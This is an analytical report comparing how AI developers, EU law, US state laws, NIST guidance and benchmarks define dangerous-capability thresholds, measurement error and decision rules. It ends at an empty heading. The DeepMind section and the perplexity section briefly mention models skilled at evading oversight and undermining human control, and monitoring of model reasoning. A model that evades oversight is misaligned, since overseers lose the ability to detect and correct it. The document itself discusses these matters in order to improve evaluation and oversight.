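In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on recent internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, still described the evidence as preliminary.

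The Critical threshold is worded in terms of what a model can do, but OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that a model had those capabilities. This put the burden of proof on showing safety. The rule is a verbal form of guarded acceptance, since a model counts as below the threshold only when the evidence is strong enough to rule out that it has reached it. Erring in this direction is easy to defend because Critical capabilities could do great damage, while the immediate effect of a false alarm is to delay some work.

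The "cannot rule out" rule doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be to rule a level out. Suppose that Critical meant being able to break into at least 20 percent of a large class of important systems, and that a model breaks into five of 50 systems chosen at random from that class. A model exactly at the 20 percent limit would break into five or fewer about 4.8 percent of the time. A developer that requires 95 percent confidence could therefore rule out the Critical level, while one that requires 99 percent could not, and both could truthfully say that they follow the rule.

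A requirement with this decision rule also needs a minimum standard of elicitation, or a developer could claim to have ruled out a capability it never properly looked for.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its capability levels so that it can respond before a model reaches one. An alert threshold is a kind of guard band, but Google DeepMind may raise it after a model reaches it, if the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the capability level. The company may be right to do so in a given case, but metrologists agree on the decision rule in advance to avoid adjusting a margin after seeing the result. For stealth and situational awareness, Google DeepMind includes uncertainty in the threshold itself. A model reaches that level if it is skilled enough at evading oversight that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without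 further safeguards.

Axios reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was also planning and evaluating as though every new model could reach the High cyber level. It still tested its models, and later reported that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, among others, at High rather than Critical. A stricter rule could count every new model as High without testing. Two developers following that rule would always agree, but they would treat weak models the same as strong ones.

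The companies still rely on their own staff to apply these rules. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the April revision an improvement but finds that the framework depends on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Anthropic's test of a twofold acceleration

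Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because it contains numbers. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible and substantial cause, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

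Anthropic defines the doubling as achieving in one year the progress that would take two years at the baseline rate. If a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in the efficiency of algorithms, the combined gain is ninefold, and two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the ninefold gain would give only 18, which is about 1.3 years of normal progress (log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3). Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which may not double the rate of progress.

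The baseline is also fairly strict. The new rate must be at least double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and at least double the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. This prevents one slow year from making the next look like an acceleration.

The definition also does not name a measure of overall capability, so one index may show a doubling while another shows a rise of 80 percent. It sets no minimum period for the faster progress either, and a shorter period makes a false doubling more likely. Suppose the baseline is 10 points a year on some index, so a doubling is 20, and the true rate is 18. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing two models released a year apart has about a 24 percent chance of wrongly showing a doubling. For two models released six months apart, with the gain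 scaled up to a full year, the chance is about 36 percent.

The cause of progress is even harder to measure than its rate. Anthropic has to separate the effect of automation from the effects of more staff, more computing power and general gains in productivity. An outside body could track the capabilities of released models, but to check the cause it would need internal records, such as who or what did each piece of research. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because crossing the threshold brings demanding security work and may affect when external review begins. The company intends the threshold to match the policy's definition of "highly capable" models, which appears under the rules on external review.

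Google DeepMind's equivalent threshold has no number. A model reaches it once its use has accelerated AI progress "substantially" from historical rates. A higher level applies to a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. If a model could do all such work at three times the cost of human researchers, it would be within Anthropic's factor of five, but Google DeepMind might not consider the cost "comparable". Both companies also measure the model against their own researchers, so even with identical wording, a model would reach the threshold later at a company with more capable staff.

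### What companies disclose about their tests

If companies won't adopt the same thresholds, they could at least publish enough about their tests for others to interpret the results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. At most 23 of its 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. The criteria cover the threat the test relates to, how the test is built and scored, the model version and elicitation, the results and their uncertainty, human scores for comparison, and the interpretation of the results.

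Several criteria concern the limit and the decision rule. A report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions before the test. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard applies only to reporting quality, so a full report of a poor test can satisfy it.

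In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts worked independently before all three settled any differences, and the companies could comment on the result. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met by one or more. No report met the other seven, even partly. None contained an example question, full elicitation details, or concrete conditions under which the company would abandon its conclusion. These were some of the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, and the companies wrote them before the standard existed.

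All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, in which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. When the test's creators later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI's report mentioned the format, but few readers would have guessed that it hid o3's 9-point lead. o3 would have exceeded a 50 percent limit in the first format but not in the second, although small differences between the question sets may explain part of the gap between its two scores.

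Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined public reporting on a much larger scale. They combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks into one database. They then checked whether each result came with the temperature and the maximum answer length and, for agents, also the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one of these details. The plan and the limits were missing for every agent result.

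Developers reported fewer of these settings than outside testers did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both groups, outside testers reported an average of 16.6 percent of the basic details and developers reported none. The database relies partly on public leaderboards, so some developers may have recorded settings that never reached it. A regulator with access to internal files would find more.

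The database also shows that scores are rarely checked, since 98.2 percent of the pairs had a result from only one party. In the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model, 94 of the comparisons, or 51.9 percent, differed by more than 5 percent, the threshold Reuel and colleagues used. Chance probably accounts for some of these differences. Two organizations that each test a model on 200 different questions, with a true accuracy of 80 percent, will differ by more than 5 points about a fifth of the time. The organizations may also have chosen to retest models whose scores looked doubtful. Still, half is a high proportion, and readers often can't find out why the scores differ because so many settings are missing.

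### Whether full reporting can replace a common protocol

Full reporting has advantages over a common protocol. Developers can keep using tests that suit their models, nobody has to agree on a harness, and no committee has to revise a list of tasks every few months. Developers can still protect sensitive details, since McCaslin and colleagues let them withhold these from the public if an independent body sees them and confirms this in the report. Outsiders can also use reports to hold a company to its own rule. If it has stated in advance that a score below 30 percent rules out a capability, they will notice when it reaches the same conclusion at 45 percent.

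A report can show that two tests differed, but it usually can't show what the result would have been under the same conditions. Suppose Developer A fully describes its simple harness and reports a score of 40 percent, while Developer B describes a better harness and reports 75 percent. A reader will suspect that the harness explains the gap. But someone would have to run A's model in B's harness to find out how it would score there, because the effect of a harness varies with the other settings, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

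Reporting is enough when a result is far from any plausible limit. If a small model solves 2 percent of the tasks with a good harness and a large token budget, the remaining differences between developers are unlikely to change the verdict. Near the limit, those differences often change it, so developers also need the same limit and the same rule for uncertain results, which reporting alone can't provide.

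The most useful reports therefore let another laboratory repeat the test. A regulator could require such reports immediately, before anyone has agreed on a protocol. It could then have an independent laboratory rerun a sample of the tests, using each developer's settings on the other developers' models. The settings that changed verdicts in those reruns would be the first to standardize.

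## How laws, official guidance and technical standards specify AI tests

None of the main laws on frontier models requires every developer to run the same tests for dangerous capabilities and apply the same limits. The most exact number in these laws is the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can calculate without testing the model.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Under *Article 51* (European Commission, official text as of July 2026), the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this class, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point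 operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the general rule is that a developer counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If it privately generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100. It doesn't have to count evaluations, exploratory research, or the training of a larger model that the new one learns to imitate (a technique called distillation).

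One permitted way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. Suppose a developer plans to run 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips average 31 percent of their peak speed, the total is 0.79 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent, it is 1.03 × 10^25. The developer knows the first three numbers in advance but can only predict the fourth, so a fairly small error in that prediction can move the estimate across the threshold.

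The Commission therefore accepts any estimation method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. Suppose Developer A estimates before training that its model will use 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With a 30 percent margin, the true total could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.04 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold. Under the guidelines, A compares its best estimate with the threshold. Because the estimate is lower, A doesn't have to notify the Commission yet, but it must closely monitor its actual and expected use of computation. If it learns that the model has reached or will reach the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.

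In metrology, this is called simple acceptance, here followed by a duty to keep measuring. Developers can still disagree. If the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, Developer B could estimate 1.4 × 10^25 for an identical model and also be within the permitted margin. B would have to notify the Commission before training, while A would not. Such disagreements are possible whenever the true total is between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^25. They should mostly disappear during training, as the developers replace predictions with records of what their chips did. The Commission could also reduce them by prescribing one method. *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the relevant chapter of the Act, includes a power to set calculation methods so that developers' documentation is "comparable and verifiable".

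The threshold is much weaker as a measure of danger. If Developer A trains a model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Developer B produces an equally capable one by distillation with 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP, only A's model exceeds the threshold. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability. Its guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose that number after examining eight models with roughly a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their training compute ranged from 0.75 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model with the most parameters used the least.

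The Act gives the Commission discretion to compensate for these errors. A developer above the 10^25 threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, using evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. But the guidelines don't specify which benchmarks to use or how far behind the leading models a model must be, and the Commission expects the relevant level of capability to change over time. Two developers can therefore agree on whether they must notify the Commission but be unable to predict whether an exemption request will succeed.

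The threshold is also outdated. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that dozens of models could soon exceed it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As in the layered design discussed earlier, the Commission can do this without a new law, but it still has to decide when to act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but the threshold was still 10^25 in July.

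### The EU Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to evaluate models in the regulated class but doesn't say how. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives more detail (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed all three criteria the year before, when they found no standards for the quality of such evaluations. The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same input data, code and conditions. A developer can demonstrate it, for example, by having an outside party repeat the test or by giving the EU's AI Office enough data, code and documentation.

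This definition applies to each developer's test separately. If Developer A gives a biology questionnaire to novices and Developer B runs a laboratory trial, both can satisfy the Code as long as other people can repeat their tests, even if the two developers reach opposite conclusions about equivalent models. Under ISO's definition, by contrast, all the laboratories use the same method. The Code also doesn't specify how close two results must be to count as "consistent".

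Developers also set their own limits. For each major risk, they must define "measurable" tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They then apply a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and accounts for problems such as weak elicitation. This margin is a guard band, but there is no formula for calculating it. If developers A and B both set a limit of 50 percent on the same break-in tasks, A might use a margin of five points and B a margin of 15. A model scoring 40 percent would be acceptable to A but not to B.

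The missing tolerances matter most when a developer claims that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which can exempt the new model from outside evaluation. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must all be no higher than the earlier model's, within "a negligible margin of error". Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks on an exact copy of the earlier model. If each score is equally likely to come out slightly above or below the old one, the chance that none is higher is about one in 1,000. If the developer tolerates increases of up to one standard deviation of the difference, the chance that all ten qualify is about 18 percent, and with two standard deviations it is about 79 percent. The Code also requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, which would make the condition harder to meet, but it doesn't specify the size of either margin.

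In a few places the Code is more exact. Evaluation teams should have at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Developers must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must also protect their models from outside attackers, which the Code describes as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

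A similar description would make the rule on elicitation much easier to apply. Testers must now match the skills of the people who might misuse the model, but each developer describes those people in its own risk scenarios. One developer might imagine a lone student and another a well-funded criminal group. If the Code specified these people's number, experience, time and budget for each risk, developers could still choose their own prompts and tools, but they would all be trying to match the same skills and resources.

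### Harmonised standards for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU planned to supply the details of these rules through harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Without such standards, each provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors could hardly compare the results, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026).

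Drafters of technical standards find AI difficult partly because a standard normally describes a stable method that independent parties can apply with consistent results, while an AI model can give different outputs to the same input. Developers can reduce this variation by controlling the software, hardware and random choices, but the test may then no longer resemble ordinary use. Companies also update their models often, and repeating a full evaluation each time can be too expensive, so a standard has to specify which changes require a new assessment.

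Bisconti and Galisai propose calling a test reproducible if the properties it measures stay stable, even if the outputs differ. A laboratory would first run a baseline test with fixed settings, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results change. Companies would supply a ready-made test environment so that others could rerun the test. The approach is sensible and similar to the experiments described earlier that change one setting at a time. Someone would still have to decide how much variation is acceptable.

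They would leave that decision mostly to standards for particular sectors, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medicine. A general standard would specify families of tests, documents and processes, while a medical standard would set, for instance, the minimum share of sick patients that a diagnostic tool must detect. That difference between sectors is a good argument against one accuracy limit for all AI products, but it is less persuasive for the gravest risks from frontier models. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether a hospital or a bank has bought it, so a general standard could include a limit for those risks.

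The first of these standards to go out for public comment, in October 2025, covers quality management, meaning how a company organizes its work and keeps records. Two auditors may well agree on whether a company has such a system, but they would learn little from that about how its products perform.

The standards are also late. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, largely because the standards weren't ready. The amending law, in force since July 2026, moved the duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

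A weakness of the layered design is that a delay in a technical document can delay the statute that relies on it. The duties for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, partly because developers could use the Code of Practice, published three weeks earlier. Drafters can probably agree on words such as "appropriate" faster than on numbers and test methods. A legislature could therefore let a loosely worded code apply first and set a date by which a more exact protocol must replace it.

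### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't set shared thresholds. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

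The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This gives developers a common numerical threshold for harm that Google DeepMind's framework describes only as "severe". However, the law does not specify how likely the harm must be or how to estimate that likelihood from a test. Two developers who agree on what counts as a catastrophe can therefore still disagree on whether a model makes one more likely.

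*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and requires them to disclose evidence, which government bodies can check. The evidence should help legislators write better rules later. The report describes the law as a first step and says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed companies' frameworks should be.

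That choice matters because the law gives companies a reason to be vague. It is much easier to prove that a developer broke a promise to add safeguards once its model solves 40 percent of a named set of tasks than to prove that it broke a promise to act on "meaningful" evidence of danger. If California doesn't require a minimum level of detail, the most precise companies will take on the greatest legal risk.

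Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits. An auditor can check whether a developer published its framework, ran the tests it promised, kept complete records and made its decision before release. An auditor with access to the model and the test code can also rerun a sample of the tests. As with other management-based rules, these checks don't require a common measure.

How reproducible such an audit is depends on how precisely the framework is written. If the framework specifies the tasks, the token budget, the number of attempts and the limit, two auditors should usually agree on whether the developer complied. If the developer only promises safeguards for a model that offers "meaningful uplift", the auditors have to interpret that phrase. Auditors also can't say whether one company's limit is safer than another's, because AI tests have no shared rules like the accounting rules that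 financial auditors apply across companies.

Before anyone agrees on a limit, regulators could ask every auditor to run one small common test, with the same tasks, harness and grader, in addition to the developer's own. The scores would show how the companies' thresholds compare. If two auditors tested some of the same models, the results would also help estimate how much scores vary between laboratories, which a future limit would have to account for.

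### Official guidance on running tests

Official guidance explains how to run a test in more detail than the laws do, but following it is voluntary. NIST accepted comments on its January 2026 draft guidance, AI 800-2, until the end of March. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guidance on evaluation protocols, published in July, still linked to that initial draft.

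NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments, but some organizations have released their own. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups argue in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the most consequential choice is what to measure. They ask NIST to recommend tests for discrimination and stricter evaluation in areas such as housing, lending and employment. A developer could follow every instruction for running a benchmark and still miss discrimination if the benchmark doesn't test for it.

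NFHA used an AI model to grade its test of how language models recommend houses to buyers, and it warns that the test will stop working if the provider withdraws that model. A protocol should name the grader's exact version, but it then also needs a plan for replacing it. The testing body can choose a grader whose files it can store permanently. Otherwise, it can compare the old and new graders on the same answers while both are available.

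The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives a detailed list of settings but leaves out several kinds of test. It doesn't cover red-teaming (attacks on safeguards by testers), studies of how much a model helps people, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes tests of agents, though the Network says many of the practices apply to them. Many decisions about dangerous models depend on these excluded tests. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so it contains no limit or decision rule.

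Even within this scope, the advice involves a trade-off that a legal requirement would have to settle. The Network recommends that evaluators refine their prompts on one part of a benchmark, typically 70 to 80 percent of the tasks, and calculate the final score only on the rest. This prevents them from fitting the prompts to the tasks that count, but it also makes the final score less precise. If a model solves half the tasks in a benchmark of 200, the standard error of its score is about 3.5 percentage points when all the tasks count and 7.1 points when only 50 do. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. A binding protocol should instead specify how many tasks the final score needs and provide separate ones for refining the prompts.

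The Network also advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's reported scores and investigate large differences. This can reveal a faulty set-up, such as one that uses a hosting company's compressed version of the model. But evaluators who look for mistakes mainly when their scores differ from the developer's will tend to miss mistakes that don't cause a difference. Their scores will then move toward the developer's, and the agreement will look more independent than it is. In an interlaboratory study, each laboratory should submit its results before it sees anyone else's.

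In a related series from the Network, *What information should AI evaluators share?* by ISED, Canada's innovation and industry department, recommends that almost all evaluations report a confidence interval. Its example is a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions, with a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89 percent. The simplest textbook formula gives about 76 to 90 percent. Suppose the questions were harmful requests, success meant refusing them, and passing required the whole interval to be above 75 percent. The model would fail with ISED's interval and pass with the textbook one. The post doesn't name its formula, which is fine for general advice, but a requirement would need to specify one.

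ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. To keep developers from training on the test questions, it suggests withholding a large share of them and letting impartial bodies run them, as NIST does in its new testing programme, AITE. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, AITE's first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet measure the capabilities that most worry regulators of frontier AI.

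### AILuminate's graded bands

AILuminate, an industry benchmark, comes closer than any of these official texts to a complete requirement for model behavior. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, publishes the benchmark, which measures how often a chat model gives unacceptable answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons runs the official test with about 12,000 hidden prompts and the same AI graders for every model. Developers get a separate set of prompts for practice.

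The grades mostly depend on a comparison with a reference based on openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table shows the bands, with an example in which the reference gives unacceptable answers to 2 percent of the prompts.

| Grade | Rate of unacceptable answers | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
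| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

A relative limit cancels some measurement errors. If the graders miss a fifth of unacceptable answers, both rates fall by a fifth and their ratio stays the same. False alarms don't cancel. Suppose a model's true rate is 7 percent, or 3.5 times the reference rate of 2 percent, so its grade should be "poor". If the graders wrongly flag 1 percent of acceptable answers, they measure about 7.9 percent for the model and 3.0 percent for the reference. The ratio falls to about 2.7, and the model's grade becomes "fair".

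The bands also depend on the choice of reference. A model with a rate of 0.9 percent is "very good" against a reference model with a rate of 2 percent but only "good" against one with a rate of 1 percent. MLCommons can raise the standard by choosing a safer reference, which keeps the benchmark useful as models improve. If a law used these bands, the regulator would have to name the reference models and store copies of them, or the limit could change without anyone deciding to change it. A relative grade also can't show that a model is safe enough, because the reference models may be too dangerous for some uses.

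AILuminate's main test uses ordinary requests rather than attempts to get past a model's safeguards. In October 2025 MLCommons released a draft jailbreak benchmark, with a full version planned for 2026. The benchmark compares a model's safety with and without attacks, so it can reveal models that earn a high grade only when they aren't attacked. Comparisons between models are fair only if every model faces the same attacks, but developers can learn to block a fixed set. MLCommons would therefore have to keep adding new attacks and check that they are about as hard to resist as the old ones.

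### From open to exact

The table arranges the texts roughly from the most open to the most exact.

| Text | Quantity | Procedure | Limit | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Developer chooses, with a shared definition of catastrophe | Developer chooses |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer chooses, but it must be measurable | Developer chooses, subject to quality criteria | Developer chooses | An "appropriate" safety margin |
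| The Network's guidance | Evaluator chooses | Detailed advice | None | None |
| AILuminate | Rate of unacceptable answers | Common hidden prompts and graders | Mostly multiples of a reference rate | The measured rate determines the grade |
| EU compute threshold | Training compute | Any method accurate to within 30% | 10^25 FLOP | Best estimate, then monitoring |

The two most exact texts cover quantities that are fairly easy to measure and don't depend on human participants. Neither covers how much a model could help an attacker. The texts that address dangerous capabilities let the developer set the limit, so a company has to consult its own framework to know whether it has complied.

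The EU could narrow this gap without a new statute. The AI Act lets the Commission supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks and other indicators of capability, and the Commission could specify a procedure, a limit and a decision rule for each. But according to LexisNexis, the note that made the compute threshold a priority for 2026 gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

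## Two proposals for a common numerical limit

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to supply the common limits that these texts lack. In July, Anterola and colleagues proposed one threshold for cyber attacks and another for automated AI research, and explained why they couldn't yet propose one for biological weapons. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based partly on perplexity.

### What log-perplexity measures

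Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage known as pretraining. The result is a base model, which later training turns into a chat assistant or an agent. To measure how well a base model predicts, a tester gives it a text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also known as the loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities over all N tokens:

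log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token, given the text before it)

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Pachocki's OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the values in the table. The third column gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct token at each loss, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed or expects |
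|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", of unknown kind |

The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is only 0.06, so a common limit in this range would need measurements accurate to about 0.01.

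Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, and that this measure stays informative while ordinary benchmarks become too easy. He thinks AI could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for research on monitoring to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross it until they can monitor models better. His example of a sufficient improvement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Anews reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a follow-up on 30 November that the first threshold should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior.

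Log-perplexity avoids many of the problems of other AI tests. It needs no grader, prompt or harness, and it involves no random sampling because the model doesn't generate any text. Two laboratories that run the same base model on the same text with the same settings should get almost identical results.

The choice of text still introduces some error. If the values for individual tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average over a million independent tokens would be 0.0015. Neighbouring tokens in a file aren't independent, so the real error would be larger. Much of this error cancels out when two developers use the same text. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of its published curve is an artifact of measurement.

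### Microsoft's result and the tokenizer

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, soon also reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base. thezvi quotes him as saying this is roughly comparable to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) describes what appears to be the same model under the name MAI-Base-2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 chips over 38 days.

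The two companies' figures are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text, with permission, and the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). Suleyman called this access to the text a special case. Microsoft is an OpenAI shareholder and licenses its technology, so Google or Anthropic could hardly expect the same access.

Even this comparison may favor OpenAI slightly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed, held-out snapshot of OpenAI's code. If OpenAI trains its models on other parts of that code, or if its models wrote some of the snapshot, they may predict it better than an equally capable Microsoft model would.

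For developers with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which is the loss per unit of text rather than per token. A byte is roughly one character of English or of code. The conversion is

bits per byte = log-perplexity / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Suppose developers A and B both report a loss of 0.80 per token, but A's tokens average 4.0 bytes and B's average 3.6. A's loss is then 0.289 bits per byte and B's is 0.321, so B's model is 11 percent worse at predicting the text. That gap is larger than the 8 percent fall from 0.76 to 0.70.

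A limit on the raw loss per token could treat two models differently even if they had the same loss per byte. If models A and B both had a loss of 0.289 bits per byte, A's raw loss would be 0.80 and B's would be 0.72, so a limit of 0.75 would stop only B from growing. A developer that wanted to keep growing its model could also switch to longer tokens, which raise the loss per token and make the model look weaker.

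thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its own series for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If it didn't, and the new tokens are longer on average, its later models are better predictors than the curve suggests.

### What a specification would have to fix

Bits per byte corrects for the length of tokens, but developers could still measure it in different ways, so the limit should first specify the text to test on. Pachocki notes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on, and a model trained mainly on books would look weak on code for the same reason. A mixture of code, scientific writing and ordinary prose in several languages would be fairer, with the weight of each part set in advance. The text should also be recent and come from several sources, so that it doesn't favour any developer.

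Contamination also matters, although here it works against the developer. If 5 percent of the test text had leaked into the training data, and the model's loss on that part fell from 0.80 to 0.10, the average would fall to 0.765. The model would appear closer to the limit than it was, so the developer has a good reason to keep the test text out of its training data. A developer that wanted to manipulate the result would instead try to raise the measured loss. It could leave code out of pretraining, report a high loss on the code in the test, and add the code in later training. A specification would therefore have to define when a developer measures its base model, and Pachocki himself says that the boundary between training phases can blur.

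Context length is the amount of earlier text available to the model when it predicts a token. Suppose the average loss is 1.20 for the first 1,000 tokens of each passage and 0.75 after that. The overall average is then about 0.86 if a tester cuts the text into passages of 4,000 tokens, and about 0.76 with passages of 32,000 tokens. The specification has to fix the passage length and whether related files appear together.

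Developers can't all hold the text, because it could leak into their training data, and they won't want to give outsiders their base models. An independent body could bring the text to each developer's own computers, run the test there and take away only the total loss and the number of bytes. It would also need to check that the developer had supplied its strongest base model.

All of this is fairly easy compared with standardizing a test of agents. More is missing from the rest of the requirement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and the window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of new abilities rather than a proposed limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't identify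 the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Progress in monitoring is likely to be much harder to measure than perplexity, because measuring it involves judging whether people would notice if a capable model misbehaved.

### What the number misses

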